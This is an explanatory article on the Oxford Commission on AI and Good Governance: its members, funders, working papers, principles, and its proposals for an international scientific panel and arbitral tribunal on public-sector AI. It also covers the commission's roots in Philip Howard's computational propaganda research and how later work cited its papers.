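# The Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance: its influence, reception and place in Oxford Internet Institute research

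## What was the commission, and what did it ask governments to do?

The Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance (OxCAIGG) was a ten-member group that advised governments on using artificial intelligence in public services. It worked from July 2020 to December 2021. The Oxford Internet Institute (OII), a University of Oxford department that has studied the social effects of digital technology since 2001, convened and led it. The commission focused on public-service AI, meaning systems that public bodies use to run services, allocate resources or support decisions. Examples include chatbots that answer questions about bin collections and software that scores welfare claims for fraud.

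The commission began a few months into the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments were rushing out contact-tracing apps and looking for other ways to use software. Its chair, Philip Howard, predicted in the Oxford Internet Institute (OII) launch announcement, *New Commission to Address AI and Good Governance in Public Policy* (2020), that the pandemic would "supercharge the pressure for widespread surveillance". Howard studies digital media and politics and was then director of the OII. The secretary was Lisa-Maria Neudert, a doctoral student there and a researcher on Howard's Computational Propaganda Project, which documented online political manipulation.

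### Members and funders

The launch announcement named nine commissioners. Besides Howard, the academics were Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton who chaired the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI; Safiya Noble of the University of California, Los Angeles, who studies race and gender in digital media; Weixing Shen, dean of law at Tsinghua University in Beijing; and Yuichiro Anzai, who chaired the Japanese government's council on AI strategy. Tom Fletcher had advised three British prime ministers on foreign policy. Julian King had been the last British member of the European Commission, responsible for security. Joanna Shields, a former UK minister for internet safety, ran the company BenevolentAI, and Howard Rosen was a solicitor in international commercial and finance law. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran Twitter's team on machine-learning ethics, joined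 later.

The commission's members held posts in Britain, the United States, Japan, China and Switzerland. That is a narrow range of countries for a group that argued for new international bodies partly because governments with few engineers or researchers needed them.

The commission's philanthropic funders were at first the Ford Foundation and the Open Society Foundations, and by the end also included the Adessium Foundation, Civitates and Luminate. Its publications carried a notice that their conclusions were not necessarily those of the university, the funders or individual commissioners, so a person listed as a commissioner did not necessarily agree with every paper.

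### What the commission produced

According to its final report, *AI in the Public Service* (2021), the Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance funded seven working papers and two opinion pieces, held eight calls with outside experts and met its technical advisers for four round tables. It also briefed senior policymakers and sent evidence to public agencies that had asked for testimony. The Oxford Internet Institute released the report on 13 December 2021, with translations into Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, French and Spanish, as it announced in *Political and civic action needed to ensure good governance in the application* (2021).

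*Four Principles for Integrating AI & Good Governance* (Neudert and Howard, 2020), the first paper, came out with the launch. It reviewed the uses of AI across government and concluded that the rules for buying and running it had fallen behind. *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (Neudert, Knuutila and Howard, 2020) analysed an international opinion survey and found that fear of AI varies widely by region and occupation. *Practical Lessons for Government AI Projects* (Ramizo, 2021) studied smart-city schemes and found that governments need in-house experts and a stronger bargaining position with technology vendors. *Artificial Intelligence in Local Government* (Vogl, 2021) found that British councils' projects run into trouble because of poor data, vaguely defined problems and suppliers who do not know the area.

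The remaining papers dealt with law and social harm. Nyabola (2021), in *Old Cracks, New Tech*, examined Kenya's AI policy and warned that AI could deepen class and identity divisions while the legal framework was still weak. Au (2021), in *Surveillance as a Service*, traced European companies' sales of AI surveillance to governments and concluded that the market needed much tighter regulation. McFadden, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Harmonising Artificial Intelligence*, analysed the role of technical standards in the European Union's draft AI law and found that the standards bodies' resources fell far short of their ambitions.

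Of the seven papers, only Ramizo's drew on new data, which came from senior officials in Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore. The others reviewed literature, policy documents or someone else's survey. Nyabola noted that Kenya's government had not yet done enough with AI for anyone to measure the results. None of the seven papers was about international arbitration, although a global tribunal became one of the commission's main proposals. That idea came from the commissioners' own discussions and experience.

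### Four principles in two wordings

Neudert and Howard organised the problem around the life of a system, from design to use. Inclusive design means that the public should be able to see how a system is built, and that agencies should check its data for missing groups and past discrimination. Informed procurement means that, before signing a contract, an agency should understand where the data came from, what the model produces and who controls the firm selling it. Purposeful implementation covers staff training, fit with existing systems, and which decisions a machine may take alone, including what happens when an official and the software disagree. Persistent accountability means regular evaluation after the system goes live, through outside audits, activity logs and disclosure of major faults and security breaches.

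The final report contains two versions of this list. The executive summary stays close to the 2020 wording, while the chapter on principles changes it.

| Stage | Executive summary | Chapter on principles |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Inclusive | Inclusive, drawing on public-sector experts |
| Procurement | Under the guidance of an informed public agency | Transparent |
| Implementation | Purposeful | Informed, through staff training |
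| Accountability | Persistent, towards stakeholders | Accountable, with monitoring and audit |

The two versions differ somewhat in meaning. An agency can publish every contract and still not understand what it has bought, so "transparent" procurement requires less competence from the buyer than "informed" procurement. Dropping "purposeful" also removes the question of whether AI suits the task. But the chapter on recommendations returns to the original four phrases, which suggests loose editing more than a change of policy. Anyone looking for the principles in later documents has to search for both sets of words.

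### A scientific panel and a tribunal

The commissioners concentrated on institutions, not wanting to add to the many existing lists of AI principles. Their first recommendation was that governments, industry and civil society jointly set up two international organisations, one for evidence and one for disputes.

The scientific body would follow the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses existing climate research for policymakers. It would organise peer review of work on auditing algorithms, identify where researchers agree about the effects of public-service AI, and supply evidence to the people writing standards. The commissioners also wanted it to evaluate its member states' policies, whereas the IPCC sets out options and leaves the choice to governments. States may be slower to join a panel that evaluates their policies, and the commissioners did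 not say how to address this.

The arbitral body would be a tribunal whose rulings the parties agree in advance to accept, either through a clause in a contract or through a declaration. As far as their national law allowed, governments would waive sovereign immunity, the rule that generally keeps a state out of foreign courts unless it consents. Companies would give up the right to take the dispute to another forum. A diverse panel of judges would have its seat in a politically neutral country whose law respects arbitration, and a permanent secretariat would collect the evidence. Funding would ideally come from both governments and industry, with firewalls to protect the judges from their funders. People outside a dispute could submit information, as non-parties do through amicus briefs in some national courts. The judges would apply standards that the scientific body had suggested, and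 would tell that body when a case exposed a gap in the research.

The commissioners relied on the New York Convention of 1958 for enforcement. Under the convention, courts in member countries (168, by the commissioners' count) enforce arbitral awards from abroad. However, Article V lets a court refuse if its national law does not allow arbitrators to settle that kind of dispute, or if enforcement would be contrary to public policy. A court would usually enforce an award over an unpaid invoice, but it might well refuse to enforce a ruling on who is entitled to a welfare payment.

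The commissioners' favourite model was the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which has a reputation for quick and technically competent decisions. But sports federations write arbitration into their rules, so athletes who want to compete have little choice but to accept it, and nobody has similar power over governments and software companies. The commissioners also expected the tribunal's rulings to build up useful precedents, but the tribunal would have to publish its rulings for that to happen, and commercial arbitration is usually confidential.

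### A disputed benefits system

In a hypothetical case, a city buys software that scores housing-benefit claims for likely fraud, and staff suspend payments to the highest scorers. Six months later, a caseworker notices that people with irregular working hours score high even when their claims are sound. The city withholds the rest of the fee. The supplier answers that the model works and that the city's records were full of mistakes. Vogl reported that suppliers to British councils often make this defence.

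The scientific body would already have published what researchers know about error rates in such systems and, with luck, an accepted method for auditing them, but it would not rule on the dispute. If the contract contained an arbitration clause, the city or the supplier could take the dispute to the tribunal. The judges would hear both sides, look at an audit, read a submission from a welfare-rights charity, and decide whether the fault lay in the model or the records and who should pay. If the supplier lost and kept its assets abroad, the city could ask a court there to enforce the award. If the judges found that no one had a sound way of testing the software on people with irregular incomes, they would refer the question to the scientific body.

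All of this depends on both sides agreeing to arbitration. The supplier might strike out the arbitration clause during negotiations, and a city with no other bidder would probably give in. Ramizo observed that agencies short of money and expertise find it hard to defend the public interest against private partners. If the contract has no arbitration clause, the side that expects to lose has no reason to agree to arbitration after a dispute starts. The city may also lack the legal power to give up its access to national courts, and the firm that built the underlying model may be a subcontractor that never signed an agreement to arbitrate.

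The commissioners wrote that the tribunal would resolve disputes involving the "subjects" of AI systems as well as developers and regulators, but the opt-in they described is for public and private sector organisations, not individual claimants. The tribunal as designed would settle who pays for the faulty software. A claimant could send the judges information, but would still have to appeal to the city or go to a national court to recover a missed payment. Neudert and Howard had started from this problem in 2020, when they warned that people often have no adequate legal remedy against automated decisions they struggle to understand.

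### Skilled officials and practical tools

The second recommendation was that national governments train public servants to take an active part in designing, procuring, implementing and overseeing AI. Because training is slow and expensive, the commissioners also recommended toolkits of good practice and simple decision charts as a stopgap. They wanted each government to keep a central store of knowledge so that departments could learn from each other's projects. They thought outside organisations might handle accountability and certification under public guidelines, but that public agencies should probably lead on the rest.

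This recommendation has the best support in the working papers. Vogl described a London pilot in which a company built a model to find houses in multiple occupation (homes shared by several households), so that inspectors could visit the most likely addresses. The results were disappointing. The data were patchy, and a data scientist on the project said the company did not know the borough well enough. One council's own data scientists then worked with its housing staff on a new version and got much better results.

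Vogl also showed why councils might find such independence harder to keep. On the Digital Marketplace, the UK government's online procurement service, large companies' share of local-government spending rose from 25% in 2013–14 to 58% in 2019–20, while total council spending there grew from about £8 million to £144 million. The figures cover more than AI and exclude contracts councils made elsewhere, so they indicate only a trend in the supplier market.

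Ramizo drew practical advice for procurement officers from interviews. They should have in-house experts do the feasibility study, run a pilot before committing, and not let vendors change the quality specification after bidding. Vogl went further and asked for mandatory minimum standards for data and suppliers, with dedicated funding for council staff. The commission itself said that regulators need enough resources, but it proposed no minimum standard or budget.

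### Trust, disclosure and certification

The third recommendation was about public confidence. The commissioners wanted governments to run education campaigns on familiar and beneficial uses of AI, such as early diagnosis and traffic management, while acknowledging flaws and misuse. They also wanted governments to disclose where they use AI, through notices on official websites and public lists of systems and suppliers, which the scientific body might combine into an international database. A certification agency with members from several sectors would check systems for safety and quality, monitor them over time, and keep a public record of those that fell short. The commissioners cited existing audits of financial trading software and video gambling machines as evidence that certification need not stifle innovation.

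They accepted that trust is only desirable when a system deserves it, and an episode from the commission's first month supports this view. In August 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, caused an uproar by using an algorithm to set A-level grades after the pandemic had stopped the exams. Julian King raised the affair in an interview for the Portulans Institute's *Better Governance for Disruptive Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The Portulans account, which drew on an analysis by the Ada Lovelace Institute, said that Ofqual had developed the system fairly openly but that it was not accurate enough. Independent testing beforehand might have prevented the failure, whereas disclosure alone would not have, so certification is the more valuable half of this recommendation.

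Certifiers need standards to test against, however. The EU's draft law relied on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards. A product that meets them is presumed to comply with the law. McFadden and colleagues doubted that the European bodies responsible for writing these standards had the resources to do so for AI, and wanted a way to include people concerned with human rights who would otherwise have little say. A global certification agency would face the same shortages with less legal backing.

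All three recommendations concern how governments should use AI well, and none would forbid a use. Au had called for moratoriums on sales of surveillance technology and bans on the most harmful kinds, and Noble had said at the launch that it was "not a foregone conclusion" that these technologies should persist indefinitely. The commissioners summarised Au's findings in the final report but did not recommend the bans.

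### Three immediate actions

The commissioners ended with steps they thought could begin at once. They wanted a feasibility study of the scientific and arbitral bodies, to estimate the costs and work out where each should be housed, who might lead it and what staff it would need. They did not say who should carry out or pay for the study.

They also proposed consulting organisations already active in the field, including UNESCO, the United Nations Development Programme, the G7 and the G20. They thought none of these focused mainly on public-service AI. They praised the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 initiative that brings together governments and outside experts, but called it fairly exclusive and noted that China was absent and poorer countries had little representation.

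Finally, they wanted supporters to use the international meetings of the next 36 months to build agreement. They singled out the UN Summit of the Future, where heads of government could talk on neutral ground and perhaps launch something more permanent. They expected the summit in September 2023, but the UN held it a year later.

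## Where did the commission fit in Philip Howard's work and the institute's research?

Before he chaired the commission, Philip Howard spent almost two decades studying how politicians use digital technology, but little of that work was about how governments run public services. In *New Media Campaigns and the Managed Citizen* (2006), he described how American politicians and lobbyists used the internet to manipulate voters and invade their privacy. In *The Digital Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2010), a study of technology and political Islam, he argued that a state's response to new information technology had become a defining feature of both democratic and authoritarian rule. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, he and Muzammil Hussain argued in *Democracy's Fourth Wave?* (2013) that the Egyptian government had strengthened the revolution by shutting down the internet, because people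 went into the streets to find out what was happening.

Howard was fairly hopeful about digital media in these books, though he thought authoritarian rulers could use them as tools of control. *Pax Technica* (2015) was about the Internet of Things, the everyday objects that send and receive data. Howard expected this network to become the most important tool of political communication yet built, and wanted the public to have more say in its design. The commission later asked for something similar in government software, under the heading of inclusive design. In *Lie Machines* (2020), published shortly before the commission's launch, he wrote mostly about harm. He counted organised teams spreading misinformation for parties and governments in some 70 countries.

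### The Computational Propaganda Project

Much of the material for *Lie Machines* came from the Computational Propaganda Project. Howard co-founded the project with Samuel Woolley, a media scholar, according to an author note on the book site Bookpath. Computational propaganda is the use of automation, algorithms and large data sets to manipulate public life, for example through political bots (social media accounts run by software).

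Sources differ on when the project began. The group dates its work from 2012 in the Civic Tech Field Guide's entry *The Computational Propaganda Project*, while the Oxford Internet Institute's *Funding Partners* page gives January 2016. The later date probably marks the start of the project at Oxford. Howard already had a US National Science Foundation grant for research on bots in September 2014, and he moved to the institute in 2015 with a large award from the European Research Council.

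Howard (2015) planned four kinds of work in the grant agreement for that award, *Computational Propaganda*. Researchers would interview people who made bots and computer scientists who tried to detect them. They would build a data set of incidents involving political bots and look for combinations of conditions that went with those incidents. They would also develop better detection methods. Finally, they would send results quickly to journalists and policymakers, so public influence was an aim from the beginning.

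The first big comparative study came out in 2017 and covered Brazil, Canada, China, Germany, Poland, Russia, Taiwan, Ukraine and the United States. The Oxford Internet Institute (2017) reported that 12 researchers had interviewed 65 experts and analysed tens of millions of posts on seven platforms.

### A study for the US Senate

The project's clearest official influence came from its work on the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg that ran fake social media accounts with the Russian government's support. The US Senate Intelligence Committee, which was investigating Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election, obtained data on the agency's accounts from Facebook, Twitter and Google and asked two outside teams to analyse it. Howard and John Kelly, the head of the network-analysis firm Graphika, led one team, and Renée DiResta of the cybersecurity company New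 Knowledge led the other.

*The IRA, Social Media and Political Polarization in the United States, 2012-2018*, by Howard, Ganesh and colleagues, analysed 67,502 Facebook posts, 116,205 Instagram posts, about 8.5 million tweets and more than 3,000 advertisements. Google gave the committee only 655 images of advertisements and 228 videos, all without metadata, so the researchers estimated the agency's use of YouTube from the links in its tweets.

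The researchers plotted the volume of posts and advertisements by day and month and compared the peaks with political events. To find out whom the agency was targeting, they mapped the interests it had selected in Facebook's advertising tool, such as "Veterans" or "Malcolm X". An algorithm grouped closely connected interests, and the researchers checked the groups by hand, leaving 20 audience segments. They also read posts from the agency's most popular pages.

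They found that the agency first attracted a group with posts about the group's own pride or grievances, then posted material meant to cause outrage. It encouraged conservatives to support Donald Trump and urged Black voters to boycott the election or follow the wrong voting procedures. Five days before the vote, its Blacktivist page called not voting "a way to exercise our rights". When Facebook took down another of its pages, Black Matters, in August 2016, the operators opened a replacement within days and used Twitter to accuse Facebook of "supporting white supremacy".

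Ordinary posts reached far more people than the advertisements did. In the six months after the election, the agency's Instagram posts rose by 238%, its Facebook posts by 59% and its tweets by 52%.

Howard and colleagues wrote in their summary that over 30 million users had shared the agency's posts, which is wrong, or at least unsupported. Their table lists about 31 million shares on Facebook, and they acknowledged elsewhere that the data did not show how many different people were involved. They measured only what the agency posted and how users reacted online, so they could not determine whether the campaign changed anyone's vote.

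The Senate Intelligence Committee published both teams' studies in December 2018. Its *New Reports Shed Light on Internet Research Agency's Social Media Tactics* (2018) noted that the conclusions were the authors' own. A Reuters report in The Moscow Times, *Russia Used Social Media for Widespread Meddling in U.S. Politics* (2018), said the studies largely confirmed what US intelligence agencies had already found, but in much more detail.

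The senators went further in October 2019, in the second volume of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*. They supported both teams' general findings and wrote that much of their analysis derived from them. They quoted Howard's team on the agency's two-step strategy and attached both studies to the volume.

It is harder to show that the senators took the researchers' advice. Howard and colleagues had asked platforms to give researchers open and consistent access to data. The senators also wanted companies to help outside researchers, but they did not credit the Oxford team for the idea. When they called for companies to share more information with each other, they quoted a report from New York University.

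Even so, academic influence on a legislature is rarely more direct than this. The committee had requested the analysis and held data that few others had, and Howard was on its Technical Advisory Group. The commission, by contrast, addressed its final report to governments in general, none of which had given it exclusive data or promised to use the results.

### Disputes over bots and junk news

In studies of the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US election, Howard and his colleague Bence Kollanyi counted an account as highly automated if it posted at least 50 times a day with election-related hashtags. The data journalist Michael Kreil objected that this was "a pure assertion" that nobody had tested. The rule can count an enthusiastic campaigner as automated and miss a bot that posts ten times a day. First Draft's guide for reporters, *Reporting on a new age of digital astroturfing*, described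 frequent posting as a good place to start looking for suspicious accounts, but noted that the Oxford threshold also caught some prolific journalists. A research review from the Social Science Research Council described such rules of thumb as contentious among researchers.

Other critics rejected social bot research entirely. Gallwitz (2021), in *The Rise and Fall of "Social Bot" Research*, called its methods pseudoscientific and said that the supposed bots were almost all ordinary people. He and Kreil had made a similar case in *The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, complaining that bots gave people too simple an explanation for political events they disliked. Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, agreed that bias and hyped results were widespread but wanted to repair the research rather than abandon it.

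The Oxford researchers acknowledged that bots are hard to identify. In 2015 Howard listed bot identification among the most difficult challenges in the social and computer sciences. A project researcher quoted in First Draft's *The not-so-simple science of social media 'bots'* called the definitions "very confusing and very messy", and *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) offered a typology to clarify what people meant by the word. But this difficulty does not justify a threshold of 50 posts, and estimates of bot activity based on that threshold deserve little confidence.

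This objection mostly does not apply to the Senate study, because the platforms themselves had identified the agency's accounts. But the study relied on those identifications being correct. The Senate Intelligence Committee did not check them independently, although it noted that later outside research had supported many of them.

The other dispute was about "junk news", the project's label for sensational or conspiratorial stories and for commentary presented as news. In February 2018 six researchers, including Howard and Neudert, published a study of who shared it in the United States. According to the University of Oxford, Trump supporters accounted for 55% of the junk-news traffic in the Twitter sample, and hard conservatives for 58% on Facebook.

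Many newspapers turned this into a finding about fake news. Schenk (2018), in *Oxford Study Does NOT Prove Right-Wingers Share and Believe More Fake News*, pointed out that the researchers had not shown what the headlines claimed, and Nieman Lab (2018) also stressed that junk news was a different category from fake news. The researchers can't be blamed for all of the misreporting, but their list of sites was open to criticism. A writer in The American Conservative seized on an interview in which Howard tried to explain two of the choices. Howard thought the conservative magazine *National Review* had "lost points on commentary masking as news", a test that many opinion magazines would fail. He said that Mediaite, a left-of-centre site, was probably on the list because the far right shared its stories as news.

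The Mediaite answer is more damaging. If researchers class a site as junk because the far right links to it, their finding that the right shares a lot of junk is partly circular. One site would not overturn the result, but it raises doubts about how consistently the team applied its criteria. Badger (2018) replied for the project in *Coverage*, welcoming "constructive debate and criticism" and directing readers to an account of its methods, but did not address individual sites.

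### From studying propaganda to advising governments

The commission drew its core staff, Howard and Neudert, from this group. They wrote the paper on global attitudes to AI with Aleksi Knuutila, another researcher who worked with Howard. They used answers from 154,195 people in 142 countries, collected for the 2019 World Risk Poll. Of the commission's papers, this one is closest in method to the project's own research, which also relied on large data sets.

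All five of the commission's funders also supported Howard's group while the commission existed, according to the Oxford Internet Institute.

| Funder | Awards to Howard's group |
|---|---|
| Ford Foundation | $300,000 (2019–2021) and $300,000 (2021–2023) |
| Open Society Foundations | $200,000 (2019–2021) |
| Adessium Foundation | €620,000 (2018–2022) |
| Civitates | €175,800 (2019–2021) |
| Luminate | $1,030,627 (2018–2022) |

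The commission does not appear in any of these entries, so the foundations may have paid for it from these awards or separate ones, though several of the grants included money for advising policymakers.

Around the same time, the group changed its name to the Programme on Democracy and Technology (DemTech). According to the description of the Ford Foundation's 2021 grant, the new name reflected a wider range of subjects, including how machine learning and other systems "perpetuate social inequality or extend state surveillance and censorship". The commission suited this wider programme much better than it would have suited a project about propaganda alone.

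DemTech's website now includes commission papers among its own research, but some descriptions appear under the wrong titles. The page titled as the final report has the abstract of the global attitudes paper, and the page titled as McFadden's paper on standards has the description of the final report. It helps to check the reference at the foot of each page when tracing citations.

Despite these links, Howard's project investigated governments and parties that manipulated the public, whereas the Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance advised governments on their own use of AI. The project collected posts, accounts and interviews. The commission described its method as research and "evidence-based deliberation", which in practice meant commissioned papers and expert meetings. Another team with the same data could count the Russian agency's Instagram posts again, but readers have to judge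 a proposal for an international tribunal by its arguments. Howard's expertise was in propaganda, and the commission depended on authors such as Vogl and Ramizo for expertise in procurement.

The two interests overlap most in the paper on surveillance exports. Au examined companies that sell governments surveillance as a continuing service, with maintenance, updates and troubleshooting, so that the buyer needs little technical skill. The governments in that paper buy AI and may also threaten their citizens, much like the governments in Howard's earlier work.

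### The institute's other work on government

The OII had a longer tradition of research on public administration, and its leading figure was Helen Margetts, Howard's predecessor as director from 2011 to 2018. Margetts, a political scientist and former computer programmer, wrote her doctoral thesis on computerisation in American and British central government and later co-wrote *Digital Era Governance* (2008), about governments and the companies that supply their computer systems. She was not a commissioner. Vogl's paper for the commission, on British councils and their suppliers, is closer to this research than to Howard's.

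Other colleagues, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, helped develop counterfactual explanations, which show people what would have had to be different for an automated decision to have another result. A rejected applicant might learn that a slightly lower income would have qualified them, without the agency having to reveal its software. Such explanations could help with the lack of legal remedies that Neudert and Howard had raised in the commission's first paper.

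The institute returned to AI in public services after Britain's change of government in 2024. In *How to Build Progressive Public Services with Data Science and Artificial Intelligence*, Margetts, Dorobantu and Bright (2024) estimated that AI could largely automate about 120 million of the billion transactions between the UK government and citizens each year. They warned that long contracts with large computer-services companies had stripped government agencies of technical expertise. Their recommendations included a central body to share expertise, digital centres in the large departments, and better guidance for staff. Only 32% of staff felt they had clear guidance on using generative AI at work.

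Much of this resembles the commission's advice on skilled officials and shared knowledge, but the institute's summary of the article does not mention the commission. The resemblance and the omission are both weak evidence about whether the commission influenced the article. Margetts had been writing about governments' dependence on technology suppliers long before the commission existed, and summaries like this rarely credit earlier work.

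Victoria Nash succeeded Howard as director of the OII in 2021, before the commission had finished, and Scott Hale succeeded her in 2025. Neither had been a commissioner. Margetts has moved to the London School of Economics, where she directs the Data Science Institute. Howard is still a professor at the OII and is also president of the International Panel on the Information Environment, which he helped found.

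## Who cited the commission, and how was it reported?

An official who adopts a recommendation and credits the commission provides direct evidence that its advice had an effect. A scholar who cites a working paper for a fact shows that the research was useful, but this is little evidence that the recommendations had any influence. Other researchers may only list a paper. The weakest evidence is a policy that resembles the commission's advice without citing it, because many groups were asking governments to train their staff and disclose their algorithms.

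US senators openly credited Howard's team when they used his study of Russian propaganda. The easiest mentions of the commission to find are in academic articles, an online library and the trade press, and they do not establish whether officials used its advice. A credit in an official report on AI in government would be much better evidence, and obvious places to look for one are the OECD's papers on governing with AI (2024 and 2025) and the G7's toolkit on public-sector AI (2024).

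The Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance said it had answered calls from national and multilateral agencies for expert testimony. But the list of activities in its final report gives no agency, inquiry or date, so the evidence is hard to find and any official reply is even harder to find. Private briefings usually leave no public record, and governments often publish guidance without listing their sources, so the commission may have had some influence that can't be traced.

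### The survey of attitudes to AI

Neudert, Knuutila and Howard (2020), in *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making*, took their figures from one question in the 2019 World Risk Poll, which Gallup ran for the Lloyd's Register Foundation between May 2019 and January 2020. Interviewers asked at least 1,000 people in each of 142 countries, face to face or by telephone, whether "machines or robots that can think and make decisions" would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years.

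| Region | Mostly harm | Mostly help | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America and Caribbean | 49% | 26% | 6% |
| North America | 47% | 41% | 0% |
| Europe | 43% | 38% | 5% |
| Central Asia | 34% | 36% | 13% |
| Middle East | 33% | 38% | 10% |
| South Asia | 33% | 31% | 19% |
| Africa | 31% | 41% | 12% |
| Southeast Asia | 25% | 37% | 17% |
| East Asia | 11% | 59% | 18% |

Most of the remaining respondents answered "neither". Worldwide, 40% expected AI mostly to help and 30% expected it mostly to harm.

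Neudert and colleagues described an East–West divide in attitudes about AI. East Asians were much more hopeful than people in the Americas, but South Asians were slightly more likely to expect harm than help, and Africans were as hopeful as North Americans. The researchers weighted each regional average by population, so the East Asian figure mostly reflects China, where 59% expected help and only 9% expected harm.

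Views also differed by occupation. Among business executives and government officials, who decide whether to buy AI, 47% expected it mostly to help and 36% expected harm. Among construction and manufacturing workers, whose work it might change, the figures were 35% and 42%. Farmers and other agricultural workers were the least likely to expect harm (28%), though 17% of them did not know.

The figures are less exact than they look. For a country with 1,000 respondents and an evenly split answer, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about ±3.1 percentage points. That formula applies to a simple random sample and doesn't account for people who refuse to take part. The median response rate was 80% in Middle and Western Africa but only 6% in North America. Gallup could adjust for age and gender, but it could not know what the people who refused thought about AI. This matters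 most for close results like North America's 47% to 41%.

The poll question is a bigger problem for a commission on public services because it was about intelligent machines in general. Someone who worries about robots taking jobs may have no objection to a council chatbot. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Global public opinion split on benefits of AI, finds new Oxford study* (2020), the press release for the paper, reported that almost half of North Americans were "worried about use of AI in public life", although the poll question did not mention public life.

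Neudert and colleagues also went beyond the evidence when they concluded that public agencies in many countries would struggle to convince voters that machine learning was worth the investment. They may be right, but the poll supports this only indirectly. They acknowledged that the poll had few questions about technology and that explaining the differences between countries would take further research.

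The results are now historical, since the interviews ended almost three years before the release of ChatGPT. The Lloyd's Register Foundation asked the question again in 2021, when Gallup polled 125,000 people in 121 countries, and opinion had hardly moved in two years. The foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence* reported that 39% expected AI mostly to help and 28% expected it mostly to harm. In Eastern Asia, the figures were 57% and 13%.

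Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, a 2025 survey in 25 countries, was gloomier, reporting that more people were concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. This does not prove that opinion has become more negative, because Pew covered far fewer countries than the World Risk Poll and asked about feelings rather than for a prediction. A person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still feel more concerned than excited.

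*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of public perceptions of AI in eight countries, also lists the survey paper in its references, along with the World Risk Poll's own report. Researchers can get the figures directly from the poll's report, so they have less need to cite the commission's analysis of them.

### The paper on European standards

Scholars cited the paper on the EU's draft AI law for longer. McFadden and colleagues at the consultancy Oxford Information Labs wrote it. The draft law, published in April 2021, set broad requirements for high-risk systems, including many used in policing, hiring and credit scoring. Companies would have to manage risks, use good data, keep logs and allow for human oversight, but the draft left most of the technical detail to standards.

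The European Commission asks a recognised European standards body to write a standard, and experts, mostly from industry, draft it. The European Commission then checks the result against its request and, if satisfied, publishes the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law, and in some cases can assess its own product without an outside inspector. Companies may prove compliance in other ways, but these are usually more trouble, so the people who write the standards have a lot of power over what the law means in practice.

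McFadden and colleagues doubted that the standards bodies could do the job in time. Developing a standard usually takes about three years, and the main European and international groups working on AI had published only nine between them in 2019 and 2020. Their plans for more left it largely unclear who would do the work or pay for it. There were also no tools for checking whether a product met a standard.

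Civil society was also poorly represented. The European Commission received 138 responses when it consulted on its wider plans for standards. Few came from non-governmental organisations and none from a human rights group, although the EU was relying on standards to help protect fundamental rights. McFadden and colleagues recommended publishing plans for standards well in advance, training non-engineers, and setting up national AI standards hubs where they could take part.

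The draft law also let the European Commission write "common specifications" itself where standards were missing or inadequate, subject to approval by a committee of member states. McFadden and colleagues saw this as a useful way to fill gaps, but worried that officials might use it to bypass the standards bodies and their expertise. The EU had introduced the same mechanism for medical products in 2017, and some companies complained that those specifications demanded more than the law did.

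This was a desk study of public documents, so it revealed more about the formal system than about what happened inside the committees. Hennessy and Mügge later filled in some of that gap in *European standardization in flux* (June 2026), which drew on ten interviews with policymakers, standard-setters and others. They found that the European Commission had taken an unusually active part in working-group discussions on AI, especially about fundamental rights, and warned that such interference could damage the legitimacy of European standards. McFadden and colleagues had described a similar risk in 2021, writing that political direction from above might displace industry expertise. Hennessy and Mügge also described the standards for high-risk systems as "yet to be detailed", which suggests that the earlier doubts about timing were well founded.

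Hennessy and Mügge cited the paper for the more modest point that technical standards now deal with social questions as well as safety and quality. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, cited it for the observation that industry members bring useful expertise to standards bodies, but added that companies can also steer standards towards their own preferences. Both used the paper as background, without endorsing its recommendations.

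Gornet and Maxwell argued that no technical standard can certify respect for fundamental rights, because a violation depends too much on context and a court has to decide whether one has occurred. If they are right, bringing human rights groups into the committees, as recommended, might produce better standards, but meeting a standard still would not be enough to show that a system respects people's rights. McFadden and colleagues had partly allowed for this, noting that under the draft law a national authority could order changes to a system, or its recall, if it threatened fundamental rights, even when the system complied with the regulation.

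Writers who cited this paper often did not credit the commission. Gornet and Maxwell named the commission as the publisher, but Hennessy and Mügge named only the consultancy Oxford Information Labs. Larsen (2022), in *Harmonizing Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, also credited the consultancy and did not mention the commission. Larsen described the paper's main concerns and its seven recommendations without assessing them.

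The AI Standards Hub, a British online resource, also lists McFadden and colleagues' paper under the consultancy's name. It dates the paper to 12 February 2021, two months before the draft law existed. Someone may have misread 2/12/2021, meaning 2 December, by putting the month first, as Americans do. The listing makes the paper easier to find, but it does not show that the hub's staff or users acted on it, even though the paper recommended hubs of this kind. A search for the commission's name alone would miss three of these four references.

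### What the press reported

Most of the coverage came from specialist outlets and stayed close to what Oxford had sent them. Global Government Forum's *Oxford University launches AI and good governance commission* (2020) appeared on 29 July, the day after the Oxford Internet Institute announced the launch. The site's editor wrote the article, but much of the wording matches the announcement, and Howard is the only person quoted. The Living Library's notice, *Four Principles for Integrating AI & Good Governance*, described the first working paper in the commission's own words.

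The Portulans Institute's interview with Julian King in August 2020 was more substantial, because he had to discuss a real failure, the A-level algorithm. But one of the institute's board members, Bill Dutton, was also a senior fellow at the OII, which hosted the commission.

The survey gave reporters figures to quote. On 8 October 2020, a day after the survey's press release came out, infoDOCKET's *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (2020) quoted the release, including its misleading line about AI in public life. Irish Tech News' *Oxford Internet Institute: Public AI opinion is divided* reproduced most of the release almost word for word.

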